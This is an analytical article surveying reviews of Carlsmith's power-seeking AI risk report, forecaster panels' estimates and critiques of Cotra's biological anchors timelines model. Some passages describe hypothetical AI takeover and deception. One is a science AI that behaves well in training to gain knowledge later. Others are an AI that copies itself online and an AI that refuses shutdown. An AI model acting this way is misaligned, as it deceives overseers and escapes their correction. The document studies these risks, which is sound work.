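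Garfinkel asked the reader to imagine a Bond villain who had to learn world conquest the way people learn to ride a bicycle, by trying, failing and adjusting. Somebody would notice and stop him. On this account, if planning is dangerous, it is mostly because a system could rehearse its failures in a simulation that people can't read. Garfinkel thought this might raise the risk substantially, but said he would want much more analysis than the report offered.

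Garfinkel was also nervous about describing AI systems by their "objectives". In his example, a couch potato who plays video games, runs errands and occasionally considers going to the gym meets the definition of a strategically aware planner, but nobody thinks a delicate balance of drives keeps such a person harmless. Talk of objectives suggests such a balance, which he compared to strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object and trying to keep it still.

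Carlsmith said that confusion about objectives was one of his top candidates for how the report might mislead. He still thought a couch potato had objectives, such as eating snacks and avoiding taxes, and would seek power if it were easy enough. Most would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. The hard question for him was whether anyone could build a system as unthreatening as a couch potato that also far outperforms people at science, hacking, strategy and persuasion. He conceded to Garfinkel that some very good scientists are couch potatoes in many respects, so it isn't hard to imagine improving a system's scientific ability without making it much more power-seeking. This concession weakens his own argument a little, since it leaves open whether ambition comes with ability or has another source.

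Garfinkel's third worry was about systems made of many parts. Thousands of people and programs with different skills and knowledge develop the International Space Station. He expected automated engineering to keep a good deal of that structure. If so, serious misalignment might come from how people connect the parts, and lessons from large institutions would be more useful than analogies with evolution or human psychology. Keeping humans in the loop would also look more promising.

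Carlsmith agreed that this would be a more hopeful world, and gave Google as an example of something that is in some sense an agent but doesn't behave like a very big person. He cautioned, however, that if engineers need machine learning because they can't program a skill by hand, much of the thinking will happen inside the parts, out of sight. He added that modularity helps only if it makes the system easier to understand or control.

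Soares pushed in the opposite direction, arguing that any AI that can design a molecular machine that works in the real world must already be directing its thinking at consequences, which is planning. Carlsmith was partly sympathetic, but wondered if a system might do such work "sphexishly", by rigid routine, as a squirrel hides nuts for the winter without taking any other useful precaution. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, carries out clever plans in the game StarCraft that wouldn't transfer to anything else. Soares agreed that a routine-bound way to build molecular machines would be the best available route to safety, but didn't expect anyone to find one. Carlsmith also gave some probability to the idea that treating AI systems as rational agents is misguided altogether.

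### Do badly chosen goals lead to power-seeking?

Thorstad wanted more of a positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that power is useful for very different goals. He also wanted clearer accounts of agentic planning and of how much strategic awareness the argument requires. Garfinkel criticized the report's treatment of instrumental convergence in more detail and called it the least convincing part of the report.

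Garfinkel accepted a mathematical version of the idea, in which the best plan for the vast majority of possible goals defined over a detailed model of the world would involve harmful ways of gaining power. But the report needed an empirical version, in which a real system that misbehaves because of flawed objectives will very probably seek power too. Garfinkel didn't see why that followed, and he gave a counterexample. People train a robot not to hurt anyone and not to walk through doors marked "FIRE EXIT". They give it a lot of feedback about violence, but the training building has only one such door. In a new building, the robot still avoids violence but sometimes uses the fire exits. It is misaligned, but it isn't seeking power.

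Another of his examples was a toy car that can leave its engine off, or switch it on and then change speed several times. Suppose it has three choices of speed at each of five steps. There are 3⁵ = 243 possible journeys with the engine on and one with it off, so most goals defined over the car's movements favour switching it on. But a trainer who gives negative feedback whenever the engine starts will soon teach the car to leave it off. Finer speed settings would multiply the journeys without making the training any harder. Counting goals is therefore a poor guide to what training will produce.

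Garfinkel recognised that the car is the simplest case and that feedback has to generalise in harder ones. A system trained only on green exit signs might ignore a red one. But he thought only an enormous failure of generalisation could lead a system consistently penalised for violence and coercion to conquer the world. A helpful assistant would have to pass through many intermediate stages to become a successful conqueror, including clumsy attempts at conquest, and human judges would have to reward them repeatedly.

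Carlsmith said the fire-exit case brought out a hazy difference between goals about outcomes and goals that work like rules. He said the report's framing deliberately covered both, although the first kind seemed more closely tied to power-seeking. He agreed that it might be better to ask directly whether a system would seek power, without first asking whether its objectives were exactly right. He also said it might be fairly easy to train systems to dislike bad forms of power-seeking even if their other goals were imperfect, and that this was one of his main sources of optimism.

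He worried about how well such training would hold up. A system trained not to murder might find the nearest thing its trainers hadn't ruled out, such as freezing someone cryonically. A blanket aversion to power wouldn't work either, because some forms of it, like learning useful information, are acceptable. He was much more concerned that judges would reward good behaviour done for bad reasons than that they would reward visibly terrible behaviour. A science AI might come to want knowledge above all, realise that behaving well during training was the best way to get more of it later, and give its trainers nothing to correct. He acknowledged that this was "a pretty specific kind of story" but said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

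Garfinkel and Carlsmith also disagreed about evolution, the usual evidence that selecting for one thing can produce minds that want another. Garfinkel thought human history was a poor guide because evolution often rewarded violence. By the high-end estimates he recalled, ancestors who passed on their genes may have committed about one murder for every four people. He argued that AI developers would almost never reward murder and might often reward a system for letting people switch it off. He added that even with evolution's mixed feedback, most people refuse to consider some acts. Carlsmith replied that the report used the analogy only to show that a selected creature need not pursue what it was selected for. He later told Soares that he didn't regard it as strong evidence about how hard the problem is for people who are deliberately trying to avoid it.

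The central question between Garfinkel and Carlsmith seems to me to be how natural a failure power-seeking is. Garfinkel pointed out that planes crash unless engineers work hard to prevent it, but nobody has to work at making trousers that don't explode. Carlsmith liked the example and said that if power-seeking turned out to be as easy to avoid as exploding trousers, things would be "really looking up". Neither of them had evidence that settled the question in 2021. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* later treated Carlsmith's argument as a leading formulation of the position it criticised.

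### Does safety come along with capability?

Wallace doubted that people would be able to build APS systems without understanding their motives. According to the summary that Carlsmith published with the reviews, he was also sceptical that anyone would teach an AI its goals through something as crude as training data. If he is right, APS systems will take longer to build but be easier to control, because building them requires understanding their motives. This would explain his low figures on both timelines and alignment difficulty. Anonymous 1 similarly suggested that developers may need better control over an AI's decisions before they can make it more capable. Aschenbrenner expected companies to solve the ordinary alignment problems anyway, because a system that doesn't do roughly what its users want is no use to them.

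Carlsmith's report argues the opposite about modern machine learning, where developers can often get a system to perform a task long before they understand how it does so. However, he was more hopeful in his reply to Soares. He expected people to spend years working with systems similar enough to the dangerous ones to yield real data. He also expected gradual deployment, with people withdrawing a system's responsibilities when something goes wrong. He thought the image of people pressing a single red button and hoping for the best was probably misleading. He also gave some probability to the simple hypothesis that AI systems just do what people train them to do.

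Soares compared "maybe it won't be very hard" to a programmer saying "maybe my code won't have bugs". His argument required only that the problem take longer to solve than the time between the first capable system and someone else deploying one, not that it be extraordinarily difficult. So Carlsmith and Soares disagreed less about the technical problem than about how much time people would have to work on it.

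### Could people correct the problem in time?

Aschenbrenner was confident that society would correct misaligned AI because he saw society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep each other in check. He gave China as an example of such an agent, with the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military, and described it as probably power-seeking and, depending on whom you ask, downright evil. He also cited Amazon, which has great power and imperfect goals but which society more or less directs toward useful ends. He expected society to manage misaligned AI in the same way, since it would appear in a world already full of other capable systems. Stories of AI takeover seemed to him to require either a sudden jump in capability by a single system or years of coordinated deception by many.

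Carlsmith replied that his argument required neither. He distinguished between one AI taking over the world and misaligned AIs as a group outcompeting people. No single human has conquered the planet, but chimpanzees have still lost control of their future to competing humans. He imagined several very powerful systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website and strong enough to hold off the others. Competition between them would not help people who could no longer compete with any of them.

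He then described two ways people might keep up with misaligned systems. They might build aligned systems that match them, which would be excellent if they could do it without losing too much performance. Failing that, they might rely on other advantages, such as cybersecurity, narrower AI tools and control of computing hardware. He considered the second approach mostly a temporary fix, and guessed that most of his disagreement with Aschenbrenner was about how much it would help.

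Aschenbrenner had thought that it would go a long way. The navy could stop shipments of chips, and missiles could destroy data centres. He also thought it would be easy to tell one AI to fight another, and implausible that the American and Chinese military systems would fail in the same way and cooperate. Carlsmith's answers were:

- Computation is mostly a cost of training, so a trained system might not need a large share of the world's hardware to do great harm. It could also buy, hack or talk its way into more.
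- Getting a misaligned system to fight on command already requires a good deal of control over it, and anyone who wants it to win has a reason to give it more resources.
- Different developers' systems could fail together for a simple reason, which is that nobody had worked out how to align any of them. They would not need to cooperate.

He expected much deception among misaligned systems, but no single plan shared by all of them from the start. An AI might copy itself onto the internet and quietly make money there, and people might never deal with it, leaving it as one more of the world's many problems. He took some comfort from the prospect of complicated bargaining between people and AIs that were not yet overwhelmingly powerful.

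Levinstein wanted more attention to this balance between aligned and misaligned AIs, and to the advantages people have other than intelligence. He also raised the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily. Carlsmith had already touched on this with Aschenbrenner, using a thought experiment about superintelligent chimpanzees who work for food and entertainment. Some might deceive their employers, but even the honest ones could end up with a lot of power because they were so useful. Levinstein added that humans aren't especially power-seeking, which makes them weaker evidence for Carlsmith's thesis than they may seem.

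Much of the remaining disagreement was about warning shots, or failures that frighten people without destroying them. Anonymous 1 was optimistic that warning shots and other feedback would prevent high-impact failures. This reviewer also thought the report's comparison with climate change was misleading, since far more actors can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. Aschenbrenner argued that societies are, if anything, far too cautious about technology. His examples were that regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over very rare side effects in the middle of a pandemic, and that no country tried human challenge trials in 2020, although the first to do so might have had a vaccine six months earlier.

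Kokotajlo thought a lot of optimism depended on warning shots, and that there were many ways of not getting suitable ones. Soares doubted they would help even if they came. He called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. If governments couldn't stop a handful of academics, he thought they were unlikely to restrain an enormously profitable industry. He also expected few warning shots, because an AI that could do a trillion dollars of damage would probably be close to being able to kill everybody.

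Carlsmith borrowed from each critic in his replies. He offered Aschenbrenner gain-of-function research as a case in which people had not been cautious, and he answered Soares with the strong reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. He found Soares's pandemic example "fairly compelling". But he thought research bans would follow, and perhaps threats to bomb other countries' computing centres, if a rogue AI crashed the financial system, tried to kill everyone with a biological weapon, and killed 50 million people before governments shut down the internet to stop it. Soares agreed that this might change minds, but thought the scenario too specific to be likely. Carlsmith had told Aschenbrenner nearly the same thing, that there might be only a narrow range of capability in which an AI could scare the world into a moratorium but not win.

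This stemmed from a disagreement about human competence. Soares expected everyone to fumble in the period around the first dangerous systems, as in the novel *Catch-22*. He imagined a lab that finds its AI drafting plans to kill all humans and retrains it until the plans no longer appear. Carlsmith thought the reaction would be much stronger if a lab's head literally saw such plans, though he was less sure about subtler signs. He added that some kinds of incompetence help, such as exaggerated fear of new technology.

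Nanda thought the report treated deployment decisions too much as rational cost-benefit calculations and gave too little weight to bias. He also wanted warning shots as a separate variable. Lifland thought the premises missed cases in which somebody deploys a system that doesn't look attractive. In the comments, a software developer who had tested programs hundreds of times on a poorly protected laptop before releasing them made the related point that a dangerous AI might do its damage during testing. Carlsmith had acknowledged such gaps in his replies to Soares, including systems that people build out of scientific curiosity, but he didn't think they accounted for more than half of the total risk.

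Anonymous 2 criticised the framing for ignoring the connection between misaligned AI and human misuse of AI. The reviewer thought misuse could provide warnings and lead to corrections. For instance, a terrorist attack using AI might lead governments to impose controls that also contain misaligned systems. Carlsmith had deliberately left misuse out of his estimate, which makes the number easier to interpret but leaves the premises on failures and disempowerment dependent on events that the report does not forecast.

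### Would losing control be a catastrophe?

Aschenbrenner gave only 50% to the last premise, for two reasons. First, if people resist obviously hostile AIs and usually win, as the Allies did against the Nazis, then the AIs that do gain control will mostly be ones that people didn't mind much. His example was an AI that maximises GDP, properly understood, but neglects opera. He compared this to seeing a political party one dislikes win an election, and suspected that such an AI might do better than present-day society. Second, an AI might have better values than people do. Evolution is a crude process and still produced creatures with a sophisticated morality, so he saw no reason to assume that training would do worse.

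Carlsmith rejected both. He thought that in most cases where all the earlier premises held, people would have badly wanted to stop the process and failed. He also expected that if something maximised hard for GDP, GDP would lose its present connection to welfare. He said that intelligence doesn't make minds converge on the right values, and that what is worth pursuing depends closely on what humans happen to care about. He asked whether Aschenbrenner would really be undecided between his own values and those of a system that was trained to maximise clicks and ended up wanting clicks. If so, Carlsmith suspected a deeper disagreement about ethics. They also differed partly because Aschenbrenner was pessimistic about where humanity was heading without AI, and Carlsmith granted that enough of this pessimism changes what is at stake.

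Aschenbrenner may have discounted twice for the same doubt. He said his 20% for disempowerment mostly counted only catastrophic cases, not subtle misalignment, but he then halved the result at the next step. He noticed that his views fitted the framework less well at this point. The effect is limited, because his second reason for the discount applies either way, and removing the whole discount would raise his estimate only from about 0.5% to about 1%.

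Tarsney had a different doubt. He thought it plausible that, in the scenarios where AI systems disempower humanity, people ought to have given them power and had refused. Garfinkel similarly raised the possibility that humans might mistreat AI systems or create large numbers that suffer, and might never give up power willingly, so that an accident would be the only way to a better outcome. He also imagined a benevolent dictator, an AI that cares about welfare and inequality but won't let anyone switch it off. Carlsmith didn't think that case counted as disempowerment if people could still direct large resources as they wished. His 95% is therefore high partly by definition, since more pleasant takeovers are less likely to count as disempowerment.

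### What Carlsmith changed

In May 2022, five months after publishing the first reviews, Carlsmith added a sentence to his report's abstract saying that he had raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%. He gave no reason there. The increase took him further from most of the reviewers. Seven of the ten whose reviews were public by then had given estimates below 5%, and their median was 2%.

The change to the disempowerment premise that Carlsmith had mentioned to Soares could explain the whole increase, since doubling that one figure from 40% to 80% raises the product of the six premises to just over 10%. Soares is therefore a plausible influence, but without new figures for the premises, we can't tell which of them changed. Carlsmith's views on timelines were also still developing at the time, and Kokotajlo had been pressing him to expect APS systems sooner.

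The changes that can be traced to a reviewer are smaller. Carlsmith agreed to reword his reply to Kokotajlo after the argument about twelve orders of magnitude, and two of the probabilities in that reply differed from those in an earlier version that Kokotajlo had read. In 2023, Good Judgment asked its forecasters a question about multiplying premises and referred them to Soares's review. Soares also guessed that comments he and his colleagues made on a draft had prompted the alternative versions of the argument in the report's appendix, but Carlsmith said he had written the version about survival mainly to address people's tendency to think low probabilities more respectable whatever the claim. Carlsmith thanked Garfinkel for useful comments on an earlier draft but did not say what they had changed.

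In many of his other replies, Carlsmith promised to think further. He wanted more clarity on goals that work like rules, on whether people might lose power piece by piece, and on what underlying causes could link the premises. The six-premise argument survived almost unchanged in a shorter version, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, which he published in 2025 as a chapter of the Oxford University Press volume *Essays on Longtermism*. Thorstad, who had given the lowest of the twelve estimates and was one of the volume's three editors, set out the chapter's argument before it appeared. He described the 2021 version as a slightly expanded form of the same argument, and noted that Carlsmith still made each premise conditional on the ones before it, which was the structure Soares and Lifland most wanted him to replace.

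## Did a panel of proven forecasters agree with Carlsmith?

In May 2023, a panel of superforecasters put the risk at 1%, compared with Carlsmith's earlier estimate of 5%. Superforecasters are people with top records in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. The panel was more worried than Carlsmith about the first half of his argument and much less worried about the second half.

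The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, started the project in 2022. Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. Good Judgment recruited 21 superforecasters, ten listed as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. They filled in almost the same form as the earlier reviewers.

The original 21 superforecasters first worked alone, in September 2022. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where superforecasters could challenge one another and revise their answers, and others outside the original group added forecasts. After final updates in May 2023, the company took the median of everyone's latest forecast. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the first and last forecasts, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from discussion, the added forecasters or the news.

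Seventeen of the 21 reviews are public. The four people who declined to make theirs public were all listed as AI experts, and they include two of the five forecasters who clearly put the overall risk at 5% or more. The public reviews therefore somewhat underrepresent the more worried panelists.

### Premise by premise

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | 21 forecasters alone, September 2022 | Final round, May 2023 |
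|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall, median of stated figures | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| The six figures above multiplied | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Between September and May, the panel's median moved further from Carlsmith's figure on all six premises, but its stated overall risk moved closer to his.

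The panel's final medians for the first three premises multiply to 42%, twice Carlsmith's 21%. Adding the fourth premise brings their estimates close together, with the panel at about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar failure and Carlsmith at 14%.

Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that a high-impact failure would disempower humanity, and the panel gave 5%. This premise accounts for about 65% of the gap between the two products on a logarithmic scale. The premises about high-impact failures and catastrophe account for another 30% and 27%, and the panel's higher probabilities for the first three premises narrow the gap by 22%. The forecasters, like Aschenbrenner, therefore disagreed with Carlsmith mainly about people's ability to recover.

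### What the individual answers show

The individual estimates from September 2022 ranged from zero to 15%, and one forecaster answered "20% or around 0%". The median overall estimate was about 0.15% among the ten AI experts and roughly 0.3–0.4% among the non-experts. The experts were not noticeably more worried than the non-experts, although they gave both the lowest estimates and the highest unambiguous one.

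The two groups differed most on the last premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. Of the 20 people who gave a usable number, nine answered 95% or more and seven answered 20% or less. Six of those seven were AI experts. The experts' median was 20% and the non-experts' was 96.5%.

Some forecasters may have given low answers because they misread the questions, as Carlsmith suspected of one of his earlier reviewers. Carlsmith intended each premise's probability to be conditional on the earlier premises. One AI expert gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% overall, but on Carlsmith's reading this person's six answers multiply to about 0.007%. The answers make much more sense if the expert was giving the unconditional probability of each event. Another expert's 40%, 15% and 10%, with 15% overall, fit the same pattern. Other forecasters may have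 thought, like Aschenbrenner, that rule by AI need not be so bad.

The wording caused other problems too. One expert gave two full sets of answers, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them because they were distorting the median. He also replaced several answers of 0.01% attributed to a non-expert with vaguer ones, such as "less than 0.5%", which he thought better matched the text of that person's review. He disclosed both changes.

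### Three answers from one panel

The panel's risk estimate could be 0.2%, 1% or about 2.4%, depending on which of its answers one uses.

The 0.2% comes from multiplying the six final medians, and the 1% is the median of the overall forecasts. As with the earlier reviewers' medians, the two need not match. In September the product was the higher figure, at 0.9% against 0.3% for the overall forecasts. The final set is still odd, because multiplying its first five medians gives only a 0.5% chance of disempowerment, half the stated 1% chance of a catastrophe that requires disempowerment. The 1% is probably the better summary of what the panel believed, because it comes from direct answers to the question. But it is a round number near the bottom of the scale, and forecasters may not distinguish carefully between 1% and 0.3%.

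The 2.4% comes from a separate pair of questions. The panel gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct or have its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because it lost control of AGI. Multiplying the two gives 2.4%, but this isn't a third estimate of the same thing:

- The catastrophe can happen at any time up to 2200, which allows 130 more years than Carlsmith's question. This probably explains much of the difference. Given APS systems by 2070, the panel's 1% implies a risk of only about 1.3% by that date.
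- The figure leaves out AGI that arrives after 2070. The panel gave AGI a 60% chance of existing by 2100, so its full estimate of the risk by 2200 should be above 2.4%.
- AGI is a different threshold from an APS system, to which the panel gave 80% by 2070, so the two answers are compatible, though Carlsmith wondered whether the definitions justified so large a gap.
- The second question asks about loss of control in one step, without requiring a trillion-dollar failure first or asking separately whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

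### Did multiplying the premises mislead them?

Comparing each forecaster's overall figure with the product of their six answers partly answers Good Judgment's added question about the multiple-stage fallacy. The two figures are the same after rounding for 13 of the 21 forecasters.

Four others gave figures that clearly differed from the product. Two were the AI experts who may have misread the premises. One gave 5% against a product of 0.007%, and the other gave 15% against 0.4%. A non-expert gave 5% against 2.8%, and the fourth person gave 12%, below a product of 16%. The answer "20% or around 0%" may reflect the same mismatch, since that person's product was 0.0002%. The remaining three can't be compared this way because their figures were too vague or Carlsmith had averaged them.

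This only weakly supports Soares's complaint. Most of the departures were upwards, but few forecasters made one, and the two largest have another explanation. The 13 matching figures don't refute the complaint either, because a forecaster who simply multiplied would match whether or not the method was biased.

### How far should Carlsmith have moved?

Carlsmith wrote that he had moved "somewhat" towards the panel, but not heavily. By then his own estimate had been above 10% for a year, up from 5%, compared with the panel's 1%.

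Carlsmith gave several reasons for keeping his estimate, including that the written arguments in the reviews had not moved him much. But he doubted that written arguments capture the full value of a forecaster's judgement. He thought much of the disagreement was about how much weight to give familiar considerations, which is hard to argue about and may be where successful forecasters have the greatest advantage. If so, his finding the reviews unpersuasive is little evidence about whether the forecasters' numbers are right.

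Carlsmith also regarded the last premise as largely a matter of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to forecasters. That seems right, but it closes little of the gap between their estimates. Replacing the panel's 40% with his 95% raises its product only from 0.2% to 0.5%. The panel's probability of disempowerment, which is an ordinary prediction, is still about a tenth of the 5.4% implied by his original numbers.

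He also said he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he is. People should indeed update less on evidence they expected. Suppose he started at 10%, gave an 80% chance that the forecasters would come out lower, and would have moved up to 14% if they hadn't. Then he should drop to 9% on seeing the lower result, because 0.8 × 9% + 0.2 × 14% = 10%. If he had thought the two results equally likely, he should drop to 6%. Carlsmith acknowledged this logic, and that he had not written down a forecast of the panel's answer beforehand. He thought he would have considered a lower number more likely, but nobody can check how much more.

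His remaining reason, and the most serious of the four, was that superforecasters have a less proven record on long-term questions. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, argued that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback on accuracy is slow and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. Tetlock co-founded Good Judgment, so this criticism comes from an insider.

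The forecasters also disagreed with one another more than would be expected from a proven method. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a median of 13% to AGI by 2070, compared with the Good Judgment panel's 40%. The 13% comes from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which cautions that nobody had evaluated superforecasters over such a long period before. The later date of the panel's final round may explain some of the difference.

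A second group with a strong record was far more worried. Samotsvety, a forecasting team that Lifland had co-founded, discussed Carlsmith's report over several weekly meetings and in 2022 answered questions from the same FTX philanthropy. Its 11 forecasters gave a 38% chance of existential catastrophe from AI if AGI arrived by 2070, compared with the panel's 6%. Some of the gap is because Samotsvety's question included catastrophes other than loss of control. Recruitment may explain more of it, since the team had found some members through social connections in effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously. But the five members who had not been highly engaged in the movement before joining still gave 23%.

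Lifland argued for trusting Samotsvety over superforecasters, though he admitted he was biased. He pointed out that a few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters had given an 84% chance that it wouldn't, while he had given 55%. A critic replied that it is easy to find a few bad misses by any good group. A superforecaster in the same discussion agreed that superforecasters sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because they have little incentive to study every question deeply.

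Superforecasters' low estimates are at least consistent across studies. In the 2022 tournament, their median for AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, against 3% for the domain experts, and nine of the eleven sceptics in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* were superforecasters. Carlsmith took the tournament as evidence that superforecasters generally reach lower numbers than his even after engaging with the arguments in some depth. One participant disputed this, replying that barely any arguing had happened in their subgroup. That objection applies less to the Good Judgment panel, whose members had to answer detailed questions about Carlsmith's report before giving their numbers.

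The forecasters had no proven record on long-range questions, but Carlsmith had no better one. He therefore had reason to trust them less than he would on next year's election, but no reason to trust himself more. He became more sceptical of his own reasoning because of their forecasts and because markets and academic economists did not seem to expect AI to cause explosive growth, though he did not publish a new number.

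Superforecasters' views on AI have also changed since then. In *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute compared the first and eighth waves of a repeated survey. Superforecasters most often expected AI to be the "technology of the decade" in the first wave and the "technology of the century" by the eighth. They could expect AI to matter more while still expecting people to stay in control.

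## What did reviewers make of the biological anchors model?

Ajeya Cotra posted the biological anchors model as a draft in September 2020, and Carlsmith and Davidson both drew on it. David Roodman objected to how she combined her estimates, and Jennifer Lin doubted that the methods behind them would necessarily lead to transformative AI. In 2022 Cotra brought her forecast forward by about ten years, seemingly for reasons that had little to do with either reviewer's objections.

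### How the model works

Cotra's forecast of when someone could first afford to train transformative AI has four parts: how much computation the training would take with 2020 algorithms, how fast better algorithms reduce that amount, how fast computation gets cheaper, and how much the biggest spender will pay for one training run. Computation is measured in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations.

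The first part is the hardest because nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra used six reference points from biology, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computation a human brain does between birth and adulthood |
| Neural network (short, medium and long horizon) | A network that does about as much computing per second as a brain, trained with existing methods |
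| Genome | A network with as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes, trained by a process resembling evolution |
| Evolution | The computation done by all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are about 17 orders of magnitude apart. A brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP a second does about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first billion seconds, or 32 years, while Cotra put the total for evolution at around 10⁴¹. The genome anchor is a compromise between the two. According to a textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, the genome anchor assumes that AI needs some ability that evolution selected for.

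The three neural-network anchors differ in their horizon, which is how long a system has to work, at a human pace, before one training example gives it useful feedback. A language model gets feedback about once a second, as it predicts each word. A system that learns to run research projects might have to work for months. The total computation needed for training is roughly the computation per second, times the horizon, times the number of examples. Cotra's short horizon runs from 1 to 1,000 seconds, with a typical value of 32, so even with this anchor each example takes about 32 times as much computation as it does for a language model of the same size.

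Cotra put a probability distribution around each anchor and took a weighted average of them. The three neural-network anchors got 65% of the weight, the lifetime, genome and evolution anchors shared 25%, and the last 10% allowed for all six being much too low. The result covers more than 20 orders of magnitude. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, Barnett (2022) called the report the most useful he had seen on the subject but, because of this range, doubted that it should make anyone much less uncertain.

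The other three parts of the model determine how quickly the gap between affordable and required computation closes. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this would double about every two and a half years. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement at about the same rate. The best published evidence at the time showed faster progress, with the computation needed to match one well-known image classifier halving every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed a slower rate because researchers had been aiming directly at a narrow, well-defined benchmark, which they cannot do for a transformative system. She also warned that she had done very little research on algorithmic progress, the part that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* later identified as the model's big mistake.

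Suppose, for illustration, that the biggest spender will pay $1 billion for a training run. In 2020 that buys 10²⁶ FLOP. By 2045 the price of computation has halved ten times, so the same money buys about 10²⁹ FLOP. Better algorithms have also halved the computation needed for a given result ten times, so the run achieves what would have taken 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. If the spender is by then willing to pay $100 billion, the run achieves what would have taken 10³⁴ FLOP. The probability that transformative AI is affordable by 2045 is the share of Cotra's combined distribution below 10³⁴ FLOP.

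Cotra's best guesses for all four parts gave the headline forecast, which reaches 50% in 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The total can't go much above 90% in any year, because 10% of the weight is on none of the anchors being enough. The forecast for the early years depends heavily on the inputs. Grilo and Holm (2022), in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, list Cotra's probabilities for 2036 as 2% with conservative inputs, 18% with her best guesses and 45% with aggressive inputs.

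### Who reviewed it

Roodman was an Open Philanthropy insider, unlike the machine learning researchers whose reviews are in its public folder. He had also written the study of long-run economic growth that Karnofsky relied on. He wrote his *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* five months before Cotra posted the draft, so they were probably part of the internal review that she says took place before she posted it.

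It's unclear whether Lin's review was commissioned. Its title, *Biological Anchors external review*, suggests that it was, but she didn't mention a request or a fee from Open Philanthropy when she posted it on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety. She said only that she had written it in April 2022 and that it had since won a prize in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. Unless someone asked for it privately, she wrote it as a volunteer, like most of the other reviewers whose work Aldred (2022) collected from forums and blogs in *AI timelines by bio anchors*.

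In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the LessWrong forum post announcing her report, Cotra asked for feedback and said the numbers were still very much in flux. She had finished most of the writing before July and had not fully incorporated the comments she had received since. She also asked people not to share the main graphs separately from the report, because the conclusions weren't yet Open Philanthropy's institutional view and might contain errors.

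### Should the anchors be averaged or multiplied?

Roodman mainly criticized Cotra for taking a weighted average of several frameworks that contradict one another, an approach he called "ecumenical". In principle, he argued, the frameworks all measure the computation that transformative AI needs. The Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability curves together at each point and rescale the result so that it adds up to one. Averaging the curves discards the information that the measurements should agree.

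The choice makes a big difference. Suppose one anchor is centred on 10³⁰ FLOP and another on 10³⁶, and each is a normal distribution over the base-10 logarithm of FLOP with a standard deviation of 2.

| | Averaged | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Two humps, near 30 and 36 | One hump, at 33 |
| Mean | 33 | 33 |
| Standard deviation | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Chance that 10³⁰ FLOP is enough | 25% | 2% |
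| Chance that the requirement is between 10³¹ and 10³⁵ | 30% | 84% |

The averaged curve is wide because its variance is the variance of each hump (2² = 4) plus the squared distance from each hump to the middle (3² = 9). The total is 13, which gives a standard deviation of 3.6. Multiplying the curves adds their precisions (one divided by the variance), so ¼ + ¼ = ½, which gives a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.4.

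Multiplication therefore gives the most weight to a value that is rather unlikely under both anchors. Roodman admitted that this looks weird, and explained that the combined curve centres on the least unlikely estimate, given both measurements. He wanted Cotra to look for the least implausible way to reconcile the anchors, and to ask whether it pointed to a single framework, rather than apply the formula mechanically.

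He proposed one himself, with two levels of training. On the lower level, a network adjusts its parameters during a training run, much as an animal learns while it grows up. On the upper level, AI researchers try out different designs, much as evolution tried out different animals. Each complete training run is one step of the upper-level search. This would turn the lifetime and evolution anchors into two parts of one process.

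Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly sided with Cotra. They argued that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative system will look like. It might learn from short tasks or need long ones, but the short-horizon and long-horizon anchors can't both describe it, so someone who thinks each has a 50% chance of being right should average them.

If two surveyors get different heights for the same mountain, it makes sense to look for a value in between. But if a friend has gone to climb one of two mountains and you don't know which, the friend is probably not at the height halfway between the two summits.

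The readers seem right to me about the three neural-network anchors, which rest on different assumptions about a fact nobody knew. Multiplying would also require the anchors' errors to be independent, but most of them start from the same estimate of how much computing a brain does. Roodman's complaint is stronger for the evolution anchor. One reader pointed out that Cotra could have made it a real estimate by dividing it by how much more efficiently engineers search than evolution did. Instead, she left it unadjusted and treated it as a soft upper limit. Averaging an upper limit with best guesses pushes the combined distribution towards higher computing requirements and later dates.

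Roodman's review doesn't seem to have changed the method. The version Cotra posted five months later still averaged the anchors, and she does not seem to have replied publicly.

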